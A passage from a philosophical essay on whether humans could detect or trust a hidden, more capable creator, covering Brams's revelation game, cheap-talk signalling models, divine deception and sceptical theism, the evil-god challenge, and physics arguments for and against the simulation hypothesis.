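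Brams resolves the paradox by letting the players change their choices after the first round. If the woman drives on and the being swerves, the being can then threaten to drive on too, which would force her to swerve to avoid a crash. If she expects this, she does better to agree that both should swerve. This might work in a slow confrontation between countries, but it is less convincing for two cars, because the drivers can't change their choices after a crash.

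Jordan (2023) argues in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games and that other divine attributes can also be a disadvantage. One commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* concludes that God would refuse to play Chicken or would change the game.

### Signals a liar could afford

A being that wanted people to trust it might try to show its honesty by making a sacrifice. But this separates honest beings from dishonest ones only if the value of being trusted is greater than what an honest being would lose by the sacrifice and less than what a dishonest one would lose.

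Suppose a roofer offers to repair any leaks for ten years. A good roofer expects this to cost him $300, and a bad one expects it to cost $8,000. If the job is worth $3,000 to either of them, only the good roofer will make the offer. But if the bad roofer plans to leave the country next month, the guarantee costs him nothing, so he will offer it too, and the customer can't learn anything from it.

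If a being could rearrange the stars without effort, doing so would not show that it was honest, because a dishonest being with the same power could do it just as easily.

A sacrifice might still be informative if it meant giving up something a dishonest being would especially want. If liars wanted obedience, for example, they would lose more by telling people to disobey than would an honest being that didn't care about obedience. But the observer would have to know what a liar wanted, and a patient liar might accept a century of disobedience to gain something more valuable later.

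*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on direct communication into two approaches. In one, speakers can withhold information but can't lie, because the listener can verify what they say. Silence is suspicious because a speaker with good news could easily prove it, so one who stays silent probably has none. In the other approach, speakers can say anything without penalty. Most of what a hidden creator might tell us about itself fits this second approach.

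### What can we learn from costless talk?

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs to know. After getting the sender's message, the receiver takes an action that affects them both. The paper shows that the sender will in effect report only a range that contains the true value.

For example, suppose a farmer has to decide what fraction of her harvest to store. The right fraction for her is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A being knows the right fraction but wants her to store 0.1 more, and this 0.1 is the being's bias. Each loses the square of the difference between the fraction she stores and the fraction they prefer.

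If the farmer believed exact figures, the being would add 0.1 to each one. If she learned to subtract 0.1, it would add 0.2, and so on. But it can credibly tell her whether the amount is low or high.

Call the dividing line *a*. After hearing "low", the farmer does best to store the average of the low values, *a*/2. After "high", she stores (1 + *a*)/2. If the true value is exactly *a*, the being must be equally happy with either message, or it would gain by using one of them falsely near the line. With a bias of *b*, its preferred amount *a* + *b* must therefore lie halfway between her two responses:

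*a* + *b* = ½ [*a*/2 + (1 + *a*)/2], so *a* = ½ − 2*b*.

With a bias of 0.1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the farmer stores 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". Suppose the right amount is 0.2. The being wants her to store 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low".

In this example, *N* different messages can be credible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. With a bias of 0.1, three messages would give 1.2, so the maximum is two. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven. At a bias of 0.25, the dividing line for two messages falls to 0, and at that bias or above, no message is informative. More generally, the tutorial *Cheap talk and strategic communication* says that talk is less informative when the two sides' interests are further apart.

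Even two vague messages reduce the farmer's average squared error by 63%, from about 0.083 to 0.031. In this model, vagueness makes the messages credible, so it is not a sign of dishonesty. *Noisy talk* finds that a small chance of errors in communication can also improve the results at almost every level of bias.

Only the difference between what the farmer and the being want limits what she can learn here, so the size of the capability gap doesn't matter. But she has to know how large that difference is. Suppose she thinks the bias is 0.1 when it is really 0.3. She still responds to the two messages by storing 0.15 or 0.65, but the being now prefers to say "high" whenever the true value is above 0.1. She is deceived whenever the true value is between 0.1 and 0.3, which is one time in five. If the real bias were 0.5, the being would always say "high".

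### What would the being want?

Brams's conclusions also depend on what he assumes the being wants. He invites readers who disagree to choose different goals and redo the analysis. If the being in the Revelation Game would rather reveal itself to someone who believes, revelation with belief becomes the best outcome for both players and the paradox disappears.

Simulators might instead prefer that nobody believed in them, and so stay hidden. The person would observe the same silence whether there was a God who wants faith, simulators who want to avoid attention, or no one at all. To infer anything about a being from its silence, the person needs some prior idea of its aims.

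Brams takes his assumptions about God mainly from the Hebrew Bible, where God often demands demonstrations of faith. In a review of *Superior Beings*, Vierling-Claassen (2008) suggests working out the preferences separately for different religions. She also notes that Brams uses the same game for God's order to sacrifice Isaac and for temptation, although these are very different tests. Tim Poston, commenting on *The revelation game*, similarly objected that the analysis assumes a single, well-defined God, when believers disagree about which one to worship.

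McShane (2014) argues in *Game theory and belief in God* that Brams's analysis is deeply flawed in two respects, and that any game between God and a human being can succeed as a model only if we stop assuming that God is perfectly good. The Revelation Game does seem hard to reconcile with perfect goodness, because the being's favourite outcome is only the person's third choice. A believer could reply that faith without evidence may be better for the person than she realises, but then her rankings no longer show what is good for her.

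Another reader objected that the Revelation Game assumes the being exists. But if there is no being, the person again gets no evidence and prefers not believing to believing, so adding that possibility only gives her another reason to make the same choice.

A more serious problem is how much the person has to know. According to the textbook chapter *Game Theory*, the standard analysis assumes that the structure of the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on without end. Open's review of *Divine Games* objects that this can't hold between a human and a god who knows things nobody else can know. Game theorists often handle such ignorance by giving the player a list of possible opponents, but the review argues that this won't work against divine foreknowledge.

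The review goes too far in suggesting that game theory applies only to players of nearly equal intelligence. The person in the Revelation Game needs to know only that the being would rather hide, not everything it is thinking. But she can't learn this from its silence, and it might lie about its preferences. A being that reasons more deeply about other minds than she does might also have a plan that she couldn't include in any list of its options.

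Brams doesn't claim to have a scientific theory of superior beings. He calls his game theory nonstandard and says he cannot conceive of a scientific test for God. In *Belief in God*, he adds that any choices God may be making are not apparent to him. He recommends keeping an open mind about whether a superior being exists, which needn't mean considering existence and nonexistence equally likely.

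## Can we trust the word of a being whose reasons are beyond us?

Suppose an observer has established that a hidden being is God, the perfectly good maker of everything else. The being tells her something she can't check, such as that she will live again after death. She might reason that a perfectly good being wouldn't deceive her, so what it says must be true.

Descartes used a similar argument to rule out his demon. By the end of the Third Meditation, he believed he had proved that an infinitely perfect God exists. As Falkenstein explains in *Descartes, Meditations IV*, Descartes considered deception a product of weakness and wickedness, which a perfect being doesn't have. He concluded that God wouldn't have given him a mind that goes wrong even when he uses it as carefully as he can.

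The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that this looks circular. Descartes relies on his clear and distinct perception that God exists, but he relies on God's existence to show that such perceptions are true. Descartes replied that he can't doubt a clear perception while he is having it, and needs God only to guarantee conclusions he remembers having proved. But being unable to doubt something doesn't make it true, and a powerful deceiver might cause that inability. An observer reasons in a similar circle if she trusts a being's word because she believes the being is good, and believes it is good because it told her so.

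Descartes also had to explain why he makes mistakes. The lecture notes *Descartes, Principles I.24-47* point out that his God must allow some error, because people obviously make mistakes. Descartes blamed our free will, which lets us judge things we don't clearly understand. He added that he shouldn't be surprised if he can't grasp why God does some things. But if God's reasons can be beyond him, it is hard to see how he knows that God has no reason to deceive him.

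### Could a good being deceive?

Thomas Hobbes pointed out that doctors deceive patients for the sake of their health, and parents deceive children for their own good, without doing anything wrong. Descartes replied that it is contradictory to suppose that God intends to deceive. Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, calls this reply disappointing because Descartes asserts the contradiction without arguing for it.

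According to *Descartes, Bayle and Academic skepticism*, Cicero asked whether a god could present false things as real, and medieval thinkers took up the question because they believed in an all-powerful God. Augustine, Anselm and Thomas Aquinas held that God cannot lie or deceive, which *Positive skeptical theism and the problem of divine deception* (DePoe, 2017) describes as the mainstream Christian view. But in *Objections to the Meditations and Descartes's Replies*, Marin Mersenne cites medieval theologians who thought God had said false things, as when he announced through Jonah that Nineveh would fall in forty days and then spared it. Descartes answered that the announcement was a threat to be carried out only if the city did not repent.

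The Bible supports both sides. The Letter to the Hebrews says that God cannot lie, while 2 Thessalonians describes God sending people a "strong delusion" so that they believe something false. Joshua Seigal (2010), in *Skeptical Theism, Moral Skepticism, and Divine Deception*, adds that a God who never deceived anyone might still let other spirits do it. An observer who heard from one of those spirits would be no better off.

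Whether we can trust such a being depends partly on whether deception is wrong in itself or only when the deceiver lacks a good enough reason. Panchuk (2021), in *Has God Indeed Said?*, notes that a believer who thinks lying is always wrong has grounds to deny that God lies, even without knowing God's reasons. But a being that never lied could still mislead people with true statements, as Pavel might have misled Trofim about his journey. The ban would therefore have to cover every kind of deception, which is hard to accept because most people think it would be right to deceive a murderer about where his intended victim was hiding. If there can be good reasons to deceive, the observer needs to know whether God has one in the case at hand.

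### What follows from seeing no reason?

The modern debate about divine lies grew out of an argument against God's existence. In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is trapped in a forest fire and dies slowly from its burns. Nobody can see any good that would justify God in allowing this. Rowe took many such cases as evidence that some suffering has no justification, and concluded that God probably doesn't exist. The step from "we see no reason" to "there is probably no reason" is called the noseeum inference, after "no see 'em".

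Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that failing to see something is evidence of its absence only if we would probably have seen it had it been there. Someone looking into a garage from the street can rule out an elephant but not insects. Likewise, a novice who sees no point in a grandmaster's move shouldn't conclude that it has none. Wykstra compared our understanding of God with a one-month-old baby's understanding of its parents.

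Failing to find a justifying reason is stronger evidence that none exists when we would be less likely to miss one. If there is no such reason, we certainly won't find a real one, but if there is, we might miss it. If the chance of missing it were 1%, finding nothing would favour "no reason" by a likelihood ratio of 100 to 1. If the chance were 99%, the ratio would be only about 1.01 to 1.

Sceptical theists believe in God but think we can't judge what reasons he has for permitting evil. Michael Bergmann, one of the best-known, says we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know of are representative of all there are. On this view, we can't estimate how likely we are to miss God's reason, so Rowe's inference is unjustified.

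### Wielenberg's argument about lies

Wielenberg applies the same caution to God's statements. Believers may think they know that everyone who believes in Christ will have eternal life, although their only evidence is that God has said so. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If sceptical theism is true, then whenever God tells us something, we can't justifiably believe that he is unlikely to have a good reason, beyond our understanding, to lie about it.
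2. In that case, we can't know the thing on God's word alone, unless we have good grounds for thinking that God wouldn't act on such a reason.
3. We have no such grounds.
4. So if sceptical theism is true, we can't know anything on God's word alone.

The argument is aimed at believers who answer Rowe by appealing to our ignorance of God's reasons but disregard that ignorance when God makes a promise. They can give up either their answer to Rowe or knowing things on God's word alone. The argument doesn't claim that God lies, or even that he probably does.

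Aaron Segal replied in *Sceptical theism and divine truths* (2011) that this argument is less plausible than the sceptical theists' own. One of his objections is that we might know that God either has no reason to lie or wouldn't act on one, even if we can't show either claim on its own. Similarly, someone about to toss a coin expects it to land heads or tails, without good reason to expect either one in particular.

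In *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, Law (2014) avoids this objection by considering only reasons so strong that God would be certain to act on them. If we can't rule out such reasons, we don't need a separate premise about whether God would act on them. Law also makes an exception for statements we can check. If God says that Paris is the capital of France, we already know this, so we can infer that God had no overriding reason to lie about it.

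Segal's other objection is more serious. People usually believe a speaker without first checking whether he has a reason to lie, and they may be entitled to do so unless something counts against what he says. If they can come to know in this way that God's statement is true, they can infer that he had no overriding reason to lie.

Law tests this with a story in which Sally draws a ball from an urn before telling you something, and lies if the ball is black. You have no idea what proportion of the balls are black. Once you learn about the urn, her statement alone no longer gives you good reason to believe it. It would be absurd to reply that you know the statement is true because Sally made it, and that the ball therefore probably wasn't black.

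Segal might answer that the comparison is unfair, because you know exactly how Sally would come to lie, whereas in God's case you merely can't rule out an unknown reason for lying. You can't rule one out for your friends either, and you still believe them. Law replies in a note that if we can still trust God's word without knowing how likely a lie is, then we can still accept Rowe's inference without knowing how likely a hidden justification is.

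This reply is difficult for sceptical theists, but they can answer that testimony may deserve belief from the start in a way that Rowe's inference never did, so it may take more to undermine it. However, our trust in other people fits our rough knowledge of when they lie and what they gain by it, and sceptical theists deny that we know anything similar about God.

### Does a record of truth help?

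Segal also suggested that we might trust God because his earlier statements have turned out to be true. Law imagines that God makes ten statements and that we verify seven. This would normally be a good reason to believe the other three, but confidence tricksters also tell the truth until they gain their victim's trust.

The value of the seven checks depends on which kinds of dishonest being the observer considers plausible. A being that lies half the time has only a 1 in 128 chance of passing them all, but one that never lies about anything she can check will pass no matter how many checks she makes.

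A record is therefore very useful to an observer who can justify treating patient deceivers as unlikely. Law objects that a sceptical theist can't justify this, because she has no idea whether God has an overriding reason to build up trust and then exploit it. If she has to allow that a patient deceiver might be as likely as an honest being, no number of checks will tell her which one she is dealing with.

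Segal also suggested that a morally perfect being would be reluctant to lie. Law thinks that if God has a reason that makes lying right, perfection makes a lie more likely, because a perfect being would certainly go through with it where an ordinary person might lose her nerve.

### Other ways of protecting God's word

Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson accept that God might be lying, but say that other things being equal, he would tell us only the truth. They add that we reasonably believe people even though people have deceived us. Law answers with an example about John, who, other things being equal, would be naked at home. It doesn't follow that John is probably naked when he is there, because he may live with people who are easily offended. Similarly, God might prefer honesty and still have an overriding reason to lie most of the time. To trust God's word, we need to know how often other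 things are equal, but McBrayer and Swenson themselves say that nobody can predict with any serious confidence what God would do.

Another dispute is about whether the world itself is deceptive. Some sceptical theists go further than Bergmann and say that if God exists, we should expect some evil to look pointless when it isn't. Wielenberg objected in 2015 that such a God would be deceiving us. DePoe replies that God neither intends us to believe anything false nor gives us evidence that would justify a false belief. A doctor who vaccinates a toddler may look cruel to him, but she isn't trying to make him think she's cruel.

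One of DePoe's referees suggested that looking pointless is some evidence of being pointless, but DePoe denies that appearances automatically count as evidence. If he is right, he has cleared God of one alleged deception but has not shown that God's promises are true, since a being could make the world without deceiving anyone and still have a reason to deceive people when it speaks to them.

Law's argument can also apply to everything we perceive, not just to God's words. In another of his stories, Olly has a projector that can create a perfect image of an orange. He decides whether to use it by drawing a ball from an urn whose contents you don't know, so you have no idea whether the orange in front of you is real. Similarly, if we can't judge God's reasons, we may be unable to tell whether he has created a real world or an image of one. Seigal thinks this is more worrying for sceptical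 theists than the usual story about a brain in a vat, because hardly anyone believes that such brains exist, but sceptical theists already believe in a being that could deceive them about everything.

In *Why Skeptical Theists are Not Involved in a Scenario of Olly-Style Deception*, Jonbäck (2018) suggests that sceptical theists can say we have no idea what reasons God has, except reasons for creating an illusion of reality. He justifies this exception by appealing to the Jewish and Christian tradition that God made people in his image and wants them to explore creation, and to the common-sense belief that the world is real.

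The appeal to tradition is weak if people learned what God wants from God's own statements, because they still need to know whether those statements are true. The appeal to common sense is stronger, but it supports far fewer beliefs. We can use it to conclude that oranges are real, but not to judge whether a promise of life after death is honest.

### A mixed record

In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* (2025), Wielenberg now accepts that modest versions of sceptical theism don't undermine God's word. He instead bases his challenge on the huge amount of suffering for which nobody can see a justification. If God exists, he argues, the best explanation for this suffering is that God's mind is so far beyond ours that we generally have little understanding of why he does anything. Wielenberg calls this view opaque theism.

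Wielenberg also claims that the Christian God has already deceived people about the future. His main example comes from the Gospel of Matthew, where Jesus describes the end of the age and says that "this generation will not pass away" until it has all happened. That generation died, and the events apparently hadn't happened. Wielenberg also considers the Incarnation a disguise, since God appeared as a man and many people reasonably took him to be only a man. According to a long Christian tradition, God deliberately fooled the Devil this way.

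Both examples are open to dispute. Some Christians hold that the predicted events happened, and others that they are still to come and Jesus never meant that they would happen so soon. Wielenberg finds these readings unnatural. But even on his reading, the prediction could have been an honest mistake, as many non-Christians think. Calling it a deception assumes that the speaker was God and knew the truth. Letting people draw the wrong conclusion from a human body is also not clearly deception, unless God intended them to do so. Law notes that historians also disagree about which of the statements attributed to God are genuine and what they mean.

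If we accept the record, however, it affects whether we can rely on God's promises. A café customer is entitled to assume that the waiter hasn't poisoned her coffee, but she loses that entitlement if she learns that he has poisoned other customers for reasons she can't work out. Wielenberg argues that God's promises are in a similar position. The Gospels also report that Jesus correctly predicted that Peter would deny knowing him, but a believer can't tell whether the promise of eternal life is like that prediction or the one about the end of the age. The promise may still be true, but God's having made it is no longer enough for the believer to know that it is.

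Wielenberg thinks the argument needs both the claim that God has deceived people and the claim that his reasons are beyond us. If God had deceived people only for one reason, and we understood it, we could check whether it applied to the promise. If God had never deceived anyone, we could perhaps trust him without understanding his reasons. Law would reject that last point, since the confidence trickster also has a clean record. They disagree about how seriously to take the possibility of a patient deceiver when there is not yet any evidence of one.

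### Is the creator good or evil?

So far the observer has assumed that God is good. Law challenged this assumption in 2010, and *Who Knows!* (Gel, 2025) describes his challenge in order to answer it. Suppose an all-powerful, all-knowing creator is completely evil. Most people reject this idea because the world contains so much love, beauty and pleasure. But a defender of the evil god can adapt the explanations that believers give for suffering. If a good god permits cruelty so that people can choose kindness freely, an evil god might permit kindness so that people can choose cruelty freely.

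If these explanations work equally well, the mixture of good and evil we see is about as likely from either creator, and the likelihood ratio is about 1. The challenge depends on three claims of this sort, and philosophers have disputed all of them:

| Claimed symmetry | Objection |
|---|---|
| The idea of an evil god is as coherent as that of a good one | If evil is only a lack of good, a completely evil being may be impossible |
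| Evidence for a creator supports both equally | An evil god would hate sharing anything, so he would probably create nothing |
| Excuses for a good god also work in reverse | An evil god could maximise suffering without giving anyone the freedom to do good |

The objection to the first claim relies on a disputed theory of evil. The other two rely on guesses about what an evil god would want. He might be possessive, but he might also want victims, and he might consider freely chosen cruelty worse than forced cruelty.

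Gel thinks the objections succeed, but adds an argument that returns to Descartes. An evil god would enjoy deceiving us. He might, for example, give a man a happy family, reveal that it had all been an illusion, torture him, erase his memory and start again. A good god would want us to find truth, appreciate beauty and love one another, all of which require reliable minds. Gel therefore proposes that, other things being equal, we should prefer the hypothesis that gives us less reason to distrust our own minds.

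John Collins had already objected that people also need reliable minds to do evil, because a brain in a vat can't harm anyone. Gel replies that an evil god could let us see our enemies accurately while deceiving us about the people we love, or could leave some people undeceived and trap the rest.

To illustrate his principle, Gel imagines one hypothesis on which our minds have a 95% chance of being unreliable and another on which the chance is 5%. If we could observe that our minds were reliable, this would favour the second hypothesis by 19 to 1, enough to raise its probability from 50% to 95%. But Arnauld's objection applies here too, because we would have to use our minds to make the observation, and a victim of the evil god could feel just as confident.

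Gel allows that his principle might rest on practical grounds rather than evidence. Physicists reason similarly when they reject theories on which most observers are brains that formed by chance in empty space and are hallucinating everything. Anyone who accepted such a theory would lose her reasons for accepting it. Such a rule is a sensible way to choose what to assume, but it isn't evidence about which god exists.

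Even if our minds are reliable, our creator might not be honest, just as a con artist can fool people with perfect eyesight. Gel quotes Law's suggestion that an evil god might increase evil by convincing people that he is good. Such a god could lie about himself without interfering with our everyday beliefs.

Sceptical theists also face the problem that if we know nothing about a creator's reasons, we can't say that a good god would be less likely to deceive us. Gel accepts that his argument doesn't work for people who hold such an extreme view. He asks them to imagine starving in a labyrinth full of traps, with one map drawn by a perfectly good god and another by a perfectly evil one. Nearly everyone would take the good god's map, which suggests that they claim some insight into what such beings would do. The example is persuasive on that point, but the starving person knows which god drew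 each map, and an observer of the real world has no equivalent information about its creator.

### What would justify trust?

People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient who can't judge a surgeon's plan may still be able to learn how the surgeon's earlier operations went. She also knows roughly what the surgeon wants, which probably includes healthy patients, a good reputation and a fee. Either kind of knowledge might be enough to make her trust reasonable.

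A being's motives become harder to understand as the gap between it and the observer widens. Wielenberg suggests that a baby may understand that its mother wants it to be healthy without having any idea why she lets someone stick a needle in its arm. Similarly, an observer who knew that a being wanted the best for her still wouldn't know whether it would tell her the truth. It might tell her a comforting lie, as a family might hide a grandson's illness from his grandmother. An evil being might tell her the truth because it would hurt her more than a lie.

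The same ignorance makes it harder to reject a terrible command. Kant thought Abraham could be certain that a voice ordering him to kill his son wasn't God's. Panchuk argues that sceptical theists can't reach this conclusion merely because they see no good reason for the order, since God might have one they can't see. They could still reject the command if they thought killing an innocent person was wrong whatever good came of it.

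A track record depends less on understanding the being, because an observer can check whether an eclipse happened on the predicted day without knowing the being's reasons. But a record is most informative when it includes occasions on which a deceiver would have wanted to lie, and the observer can't identify those occasions without some idea of what a deceiver would be trying to achieve.

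## Could the inhabitants of a simulated world find out?

Simulators would also be hidden creators, but they need not be good, or even much wiser than we are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that we should take the possibility of simulators seriously even if we never find a trace of them. He considers civilisations with enough computing power to simulate the entire mental history of their ancestors, and assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. He concludes that at least one of these statements is true:

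1. Almost no civilisations at our level ever become able to run such simulations.
2. Almost none of those that become able to run them want to.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument depends on a simple fraction. Let *p* be the proportion of civilisations that become able to run the simulations, *i* the proportion of those that want to, and *N* the average number that each interested civilisation runs. If a simulated history contains as many people as a real one on average, then

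fraction of people who are simulated = *piN* / (*piN* + 1).

Suppose 10% of civilisations become able to run simulations, 1% of those want to, and each of those runs a million simulations. There are then 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 simulated histories for every real one, so 1,000/1,001 of all people, or 99.9%, are simulated. With a million simulations each, the simulated share of people falls below 1% only if fewer than about one civilisation in 100 million is both able and willing to run them, which would make the first or second statement true.

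Bostrom applies this fraction to us by making another assumption. If you know that 99.9% of people with experiences like yours are simulated, and nothing else tells you which kind you are, he thinks you should be 99.9% sure that you are simulated. One objection is that simulated minds might count for less because they use less energy. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) replies that numbers could make up for this. If each simulation used a millionth of the energy of a human brain but there were a billion of them, a random observer would still probably be in a simulation. Bostrom suggests dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three statements rather than concluding that we are simulated.

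Simulators need not be deceivers either. Bostrom (2005), in *Why Make a Matrix?*, asks how the machines in *The Matrix* could justify a world whose inhabitants are "systematically deceived about their fundamental reality". But historians who simulated the fourteenth century to study the plague might not care what its inhabitants believed about the origin of the universe. The inhabitants could be wrong about it without anyone intending to mislead them, and on Chalmers' view most of their everyday beliefs would be true. The historians would become deceivers if they covered up errors in the simulation to stop the inhabitants from discovering it.

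### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of a universe. To calculate the strong nuclear force, which holds protons together, they replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. The simulated regions are a few femtometres wide (a femtometre is 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton). In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage ask what we would notice if someone had computed our universe in the same way.

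Simulators would have a reason to keep the grid coarse. In the calculations that Beane and colleagues examined, halving the distance between grid points takes about 64 times as much computing, and doubling the width of the region takes about 32 times as much.

A grid limits how much energy a particle can have. In quantum physics, particles behave like waves, and more energetic particles have shorter wavelengths. A wave on a grid needs at least one point for its crest and another for its trough, so its wavelength can't be shorter than twice the distance between points. A finer grid therefore has a higher limit.

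A cubic grid also makes this limit depend on direction. Neighbouring points are closer together along an edge than along a diagonal, like the squares on a chessboard. According to Beane and colleagues' equation for massless particles such as photons, the maximum energy is about 1.5 times as high along the long diagonal of the cubes as along an edge. At low energies, the wavelength is so much longer than the gaps between points that the difference disappears.

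The best place to look is therefore among the most energetic particles we detect, which are cosmic rays. If the points were more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, the grid would cut off cosmic rays at lower energies than we observe. A grid at this limit would have about a trillion points across the width of a proton. If the real spacing were close to the limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly from across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Beane and colleagues derived the spacing limit from the energies alone and didn't search the arrival directions for this pattern. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists a direction-dependent energy limit as a possible sign of a simulation.

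Another process, collisions with the cosmic background radiation, may hide a finer grid. Very energetic protons lose energy in these collisions, so few of them reach us from far away. The loss is usually estimated to begin at about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts. Beane and colleagues use a figure about ten times higher, while the usual one would allow a somewhat coarser grid. If the grid's own energy limit is much higher than the point where these losses begin, the collisions remove the particles that could have revealed it.

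### What the test assumes about the simulators

Beane and colleagues assume that simulators would develop their methods much as our physicists have, and that our universe is an early simulation that uses a cubic grid and the least computationally demanding technique available. They also assume that the simulators have solved problems that our physicists had not, including how to put gravity on a grid. They admit that physicists can already correct many of the errors a grid causes, so only the very earliest universe simulations would be likely to lack these corrections. The corrections would not remove the limit on energy, but they would make other traces much fainter. A grid of another shape should leave a different pattern.

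"Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation" (Beane, Davoudi and Savage, 2012) considers a universe simulated on a grid of points in space and time. It concludes that simulators with finite resources must leave some distance between the points, so the simulated could always, in principle, discover the simulators. This is too optimistic, because the grid could be too fine for any instrument its inhabitants could build, and simulators might not use a grid at all.

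Finding a cubic pattern wouldn't prove that anyone had made the universe. Space might naturally consist of separate points, and Beane and colleagues mention that a background field with a preferred direction could also make some directions differ from others. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that we are simulated, and that a visible cubic pattern has a 1% chance of appearing in a simulated universe and a 0.1% chance in an unsimulated one. Finding the pattern would raise your estimate to about 53%. A thorough search that found nothing would lower it only to 9.9%, because you expected few simulated universes to show the pattern.

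### Would a simulation need too much energy?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* that no universe with our physics could simulate ours. He begins with a limit on how much information a region can contain. This limit depends on the region's surface area, at roughly one bit for each square with sides of one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres). He then uses the minimum energy that a computer must spend to erase a bit. This gives the cost of setting up three simulations:

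| Simulation | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy to begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | About 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | Far more than the visible universe contains |
| The Earth | About 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits | The whole mass of a star cluster, converted to energy |
| The Earth in less detail | About 10⁻²³ m | 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits | The Sun's output for two minutes |

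The level of detail in the last row is based on observations of neutrinos, particles that can pass through the Earth. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole has detected neutrinos so energetic that, by Vazza's reasoning, a coarser simulation of the Earth's interior couldn't have carried them. An advanced civilisation might have enough energy to begin this simulation, but running it would be much harder. Vazza calculates that even a black hole used as the fastest computer physics allows would need a geologically long time to simulate one second.

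Edge and Brown (2026) replied in a commentary on the paper. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, the essay announcing that reply, argues that Vazza estimated the resources needed for the wrong kind of simulation. Bostrom said in 2003 that simulating everything down to the quantum level was infeasible without radically new physics. He thought simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in a highly compressed form, and fill in microscopic details when someone observed them. On this view, simulators could make the neutrino detector at the South Pole give the right reading without simulating a neutrino's path through the Earth.

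This makes an enormous difference to how much computing a simulation needs. Bostrom estimated that simulating all the human brains in history would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could do this in less than a millionth of a second. The essay goes further and suggests that simulating experience may take very little computing, citing research that people take in only about 10 bits per second from everything their senses receive. That figure is less relevant than it looks, because it measures how much information people extract from their surroundings to make decisions, not how much computing a mind needs.

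Vazza accepts that his argument doesn't rule out a simulation of a single person's experience. He thinks a shared world would be much more demanding, since everyone's experiments have to agree. According to the essay, he asserts this without showing it. Bostrom allowed for exceptions to filling in details only as needed, when people build devices that rely on unobserved microscopic processes and can check the results independently. A computer that factors a long number is one such device. Its users could detect plausible but wrong digits, so simulators would have to do the computer's work or interfere with the users' arithmetic. But doing the work of all our computers would still take vastly less computation than simulating every part of the planet.

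In a 2026 Mastodon post, Vazza stood by his conclusion and joked that the two sides could go on forever telling each other they had missed the point. His calculation is a good reason to reject the idea that we live in a simulation that computes the whole Earth in fine detail using our physics, but Bostrom's argument doesn't require that kind of simulation.

### Can our physics tell us about theirs?

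Vazza's result also depends on what the simulators' universe is like. He kept the equations of our physics but randomly varied six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, over 20 orders of magnitude. He then looked for universes where roughly the power of a nuclear reactor could run the less detailed Earth in real time, adjusted for each universe's age. Some combinations worked, but their constants differed from ours by orders of magnitude.

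We can learn something about the outer universe from this only if its equations are the same as ours. Vazza imagines conscious creatures inside the video game *Pac-Man*. They might work out that their world was made of small blocks, and even guess correctly that it was a simulation. But they would probably measure energy in the "Power Pellets" they eat, and would have no way to discover that the universe outside had gravity or a third dimension.

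Bostrom's simulators are simulating their own ancestors, so if the simulation is accurate, the physics its inhabitants discover should be roughly the simulators' own. Vazza's limits would then apply to them, and the main counterargument is that they would simulate only part of the world in detail. If the simulators instead invented our laws of nature, we could infer hardly anything from our measurements about the limits on what they could do.

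### Does logic rule out a simulation?

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) reach a stronger conclusion than Vazza in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, arguing that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". Their argument begins with a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. If a set of axioms is consistent, could be listed by a computer, and is rich enough to express ordinary arithmetic, then some true statements about numbers cannot be proved from it.

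Faizal and colleagues treat a complete theory of physics as a set of axioms of this kind. They infer that some physical facts, perhaps including the detailed states of black holes, don't follow from any step-by-step calculation. To account for these facts, they add a source of truth that no algorithm can reproduce, and claim that this richer structure produces the universe. They conclude that our universe can't be a simulation, since a simulation can only carry out an algorithm.

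In *Provability vs. Execution*, Redden (2025) objects that Faizal and colleagues have confused proving facts about a system with running it. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Whether a pattern will eventually settle down is undecidable, meaning that no general method can answer the question for every starting pattern. But a computer can still work out any pattern's next step by counting neighbours. To show that nobody could simulate our universe, Faizal and colleagues would need evidence that getting from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem, and Redden says nobody has any.

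This objection seems right. *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument* (2026) asked for clarification of the theory's "non-algorithmic understanding", which might seem to give human minds a special role. The published *Reply* says the argument concerns reality itself, independent of any human observer, and that some truths beyond any algorithm will be "actualized in the physical world". But that claim itself needs evidence. Even if it were true, it would rule out only an exact simulation of such a world. We might live in a cruder simulation that contained nothing uncomputable, and mistakenly believe otherwise.

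*A Relative Church-Turing-Deutsch Thesis from Special Relativity and Undecidability* (2022) conjectures that finding a proof that we are simulated is an undecidable problem. Even if this is true, undecidability normally means only that no single method works in every case, so the inhabitants of a badly made simulation might still find overwhelming evidence that they are simulated.

### Perfect and imperfect simulations

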